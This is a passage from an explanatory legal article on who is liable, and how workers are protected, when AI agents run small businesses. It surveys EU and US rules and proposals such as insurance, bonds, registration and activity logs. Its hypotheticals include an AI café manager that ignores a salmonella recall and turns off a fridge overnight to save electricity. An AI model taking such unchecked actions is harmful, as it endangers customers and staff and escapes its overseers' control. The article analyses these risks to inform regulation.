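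Even if Luna's dismissal of an employee had happened in Europe, Article 22 might not have applied, because people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation. That defence is weaker if the reviewer approves everything. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score was itself an automated decision if a bank relied heavily on it when refusing a loan. The same argument could apply to a head office that spent only a minute reviewing each dismissal its AI manager recommended. Article 22 is less useful against Mona's midnight messages, which are annoying but may not be "decisions" with a significant effect.

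The EU's AI Act classes software that recruits, monitors or dismisses workers as high-risk. Employers who use it must tell their staff, keep its logs and assign oversight to somebody with the necessary competence and authority. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments, postpones them to 2 December 2027.

American workers have fewer protections of this kind. In 2025 California's legislature passed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that its restrictions were too broad. California has regulations against discriminatory employment software, but they apply only to employers with at least five employees. Andon Market had three employees, but their formal employer is Andon Labs, whose own team of eight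 should bring the total above the threshold.

| Rule | Main protection against an AI manager | Does it cover a small shop? |
|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive | A human must decide on suspension or dismissal | Probably not, unless a country extends it |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Limits on significant decisions by software alone | Yes, in the EU |
| AI Act | Competent human oversight, notice to staff and logs, from December 2027 | Yes, in the EU |
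| California's regulations | Ban on discriminatory software | Only if the employer has five or more employees |
| Illinois law, since January 2026 | Notice that the employer uses AI, and a ban on discriminatory use | Yes, generally from one employee |

None of the American rules in the table requires a human to make the final decision. Luna could have dismissed its employee without any review, as long as the reason was lawful.

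### Proposals for businesses with few humans

Making companies name a responsible person would help victims who cannot find the owner. Davis proposes a version of this, calling for companies to reveal their owners and directors, and British law already requires every company to have at least one human director. Bayern objects that an organiser could give a false name. A real name can also be nearly useless. If a company pays a student $500 to be its responsible person, the student becomes a moral crumple zone, blamed for software that he or she has no power over. The law would need to require that the named person can read the AI agent's messages, spend the company's money on putting things right, and switch the agent off.

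Compulsory insurance would compensate victims when the company responsible has no money. The European Parliament suggested it for robots in 2017, along with a compensation fund for victims of uninsured ones, but the EU has not adopted the idea. Suppose one AI-managed café in 1,000 causes an injury each year and the average claim is $200,000. Insurance would cost each café $200 a year plus the insurer's expenses, which even a struggling business could afford. But nobody knows the actual injury rate, and if it were one in 50, the cost would be $4,000 plus expenses. Insurers would have to guess at first, and some might refuse to provide cover. Those that did provide it would have a reason to inspect these businesses and charge careless ones more.

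A bond is simpler. The company deposits, say, $10,000 with a public authority before it opens, and people it harms can claim against the deposit. This could quickly pay for two broken mugs or a clerk's last week of wages, but it would not cover a serious injury. The objection is that a bond ties up money that honest small businesses need.

Registration would help when nobody knows whom an AI agent acts for. In 2014 Bayern suggested that a state could recognise companies run by software if they paid an annual fee, provided a digital address for court papers and satisfied any judgments against them. A company that ignored a court would lose its right to operate. Alan Chan and colleagues have proposed identifiers for AI agents, so that a supplier who gets a strange order could trace it to an operator. The main objection, based on LoPucki's argument about competition between governments, is that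 a company could register wherever the rules are weakest.

That objection is much stronger for an online business than for a café. A state may have to accept another state's rules about who manages a company, but it can still decide who sells food within its borders. A city could require a café to register its AI manager to get a food permit, wherever the company was formed.

Chan and colleagues also discuss activity logs, which would help victims prove what an agent did. If a customer claims that the agent ignored a warning, the log should contain the warning and whatever the agent did next. Logs also threaten privacy, because they may include details such as a barista's reasons for taking sick leave. A reasonable compromise would be to keep logs sealed until a court or an inspector asks for them, and then to unseal only the entries for the relevant days.

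The Platform Work Directive already limits what software may decide about workers, which addresses dismissals that no person has considered. Ben Green's objection to human oversight applies here too, since the person who must decide can still approve whatever the software suggests. The limit would be more effective if the employer also had to record who decided, what evidence that person read and whether they spoke to the worker.

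Krook proposes stricter liability. People who use AI agents, and people who carry out tasks for the agents, would be liable for commonly known risks even without intending harm. Developers would be strictly liable for harm to the public. The rule on known risks seems fair for users, who choose to deploy an agent and profit from it, but it is much harsher on someone who accepts a $10 errand and sees only one part of the plan.

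Of these measures, compulsory insurance would probably do the most for people with serious injuries, because it pays even when the owner has vanished. It would do little for someone who lost $20. A regulator would have to act for many customers at once to address losses that small.

### A poisoned customer

Suppose a café in the EU has an AI manager and two employees. In 2028 a supplier emails to recall a batch of cooked chicken that contains salmonella. The AI manager files the email and does nothing more about it. The next day an employee makes a sandwich with the chicken and serves it to a customer, who spends a week in hospital. Her lost pay and compensation for pain come to €20,000.

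The customer's best claim is against the company that runs the café. It made the sandwich, so it is the manufacturer of a defective product and must pay even if nobody was careless. She has to prove that the sandwich made her ill, but she doesn't have to prove anything about the AI manager. Helpful evidence would include a receipt, a laboratory test that matches her infection to the recalled batch, or other customers who fell ill after eating the same thing.

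She can also sue the company that produced the chicken, using the same test results. Its recall email doesn't cancel her claim, because the chicken was already contaminated when it left the factory. Either company may have to pay her the full €20,000. The companies can then argue over how to split that amount, and the unread email will matter a great deal in that argument.

A claim against the developer of the AI manager is harder. The customer would have to show that the software was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that a safer version would have kept the sandwich from reaching her. Her main evidence is the log. If it records that the email arrived and that the agent did nothing, a court may well find the software defective. The developer might reply that it had told cafés to have a person check all food-safety messages. The café's owner could then be personally liable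 for ignoring that instruction. The company that built the underlying language model is further removed, and she would probably sue it only if nobody else could pay.

The customer has little basis for suing the employee, even though she is the person the customer saw. The recall went to the AI manager's inbox, so the employee had no way of knowing about it. The customer would have to prove that the employee was careless, perhaps by serving chicken that smelled bad. Even then, an employer normally answers for its employees' carelessness at work and is much more likely to be able to pay.

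The employee is more likely to lose her job than her savings. If the AI manager recommends dismissing her for serving the sandwich, she can demand that a human consider the case, and she can challenge the decision in court. Her best defence is the same unread email, which her employer holds. Under the GDPR she can ask for the data that the café keeps about her, but an email about chicken may not count as data about her. She should therefore ask for the log as soon as there is a dispute. A rule that opened logs to workers as well as inspectors would make it much harder for the café to refuse.

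The producer owes nothing if the chicken was fine when it arrived and spoiled because the AI manager turned off the fridge overnight to save electricity. If the café's company has only €4,000 and no insurance, the customer can collect a fifth of her loss from it and must prove a case against the developer or the owner to recover the rest.

If the founder had followed Bayern's four steps and left, there would be no owner to question. The customer would send her claim to the company's registered address. If the company's software failed to hire a lawyer, she could win by default, but she would still collect only €4,000. To get more, she would have to find the founder and prove that it was careless to let software run a kitchen with nobody to check the fridge.
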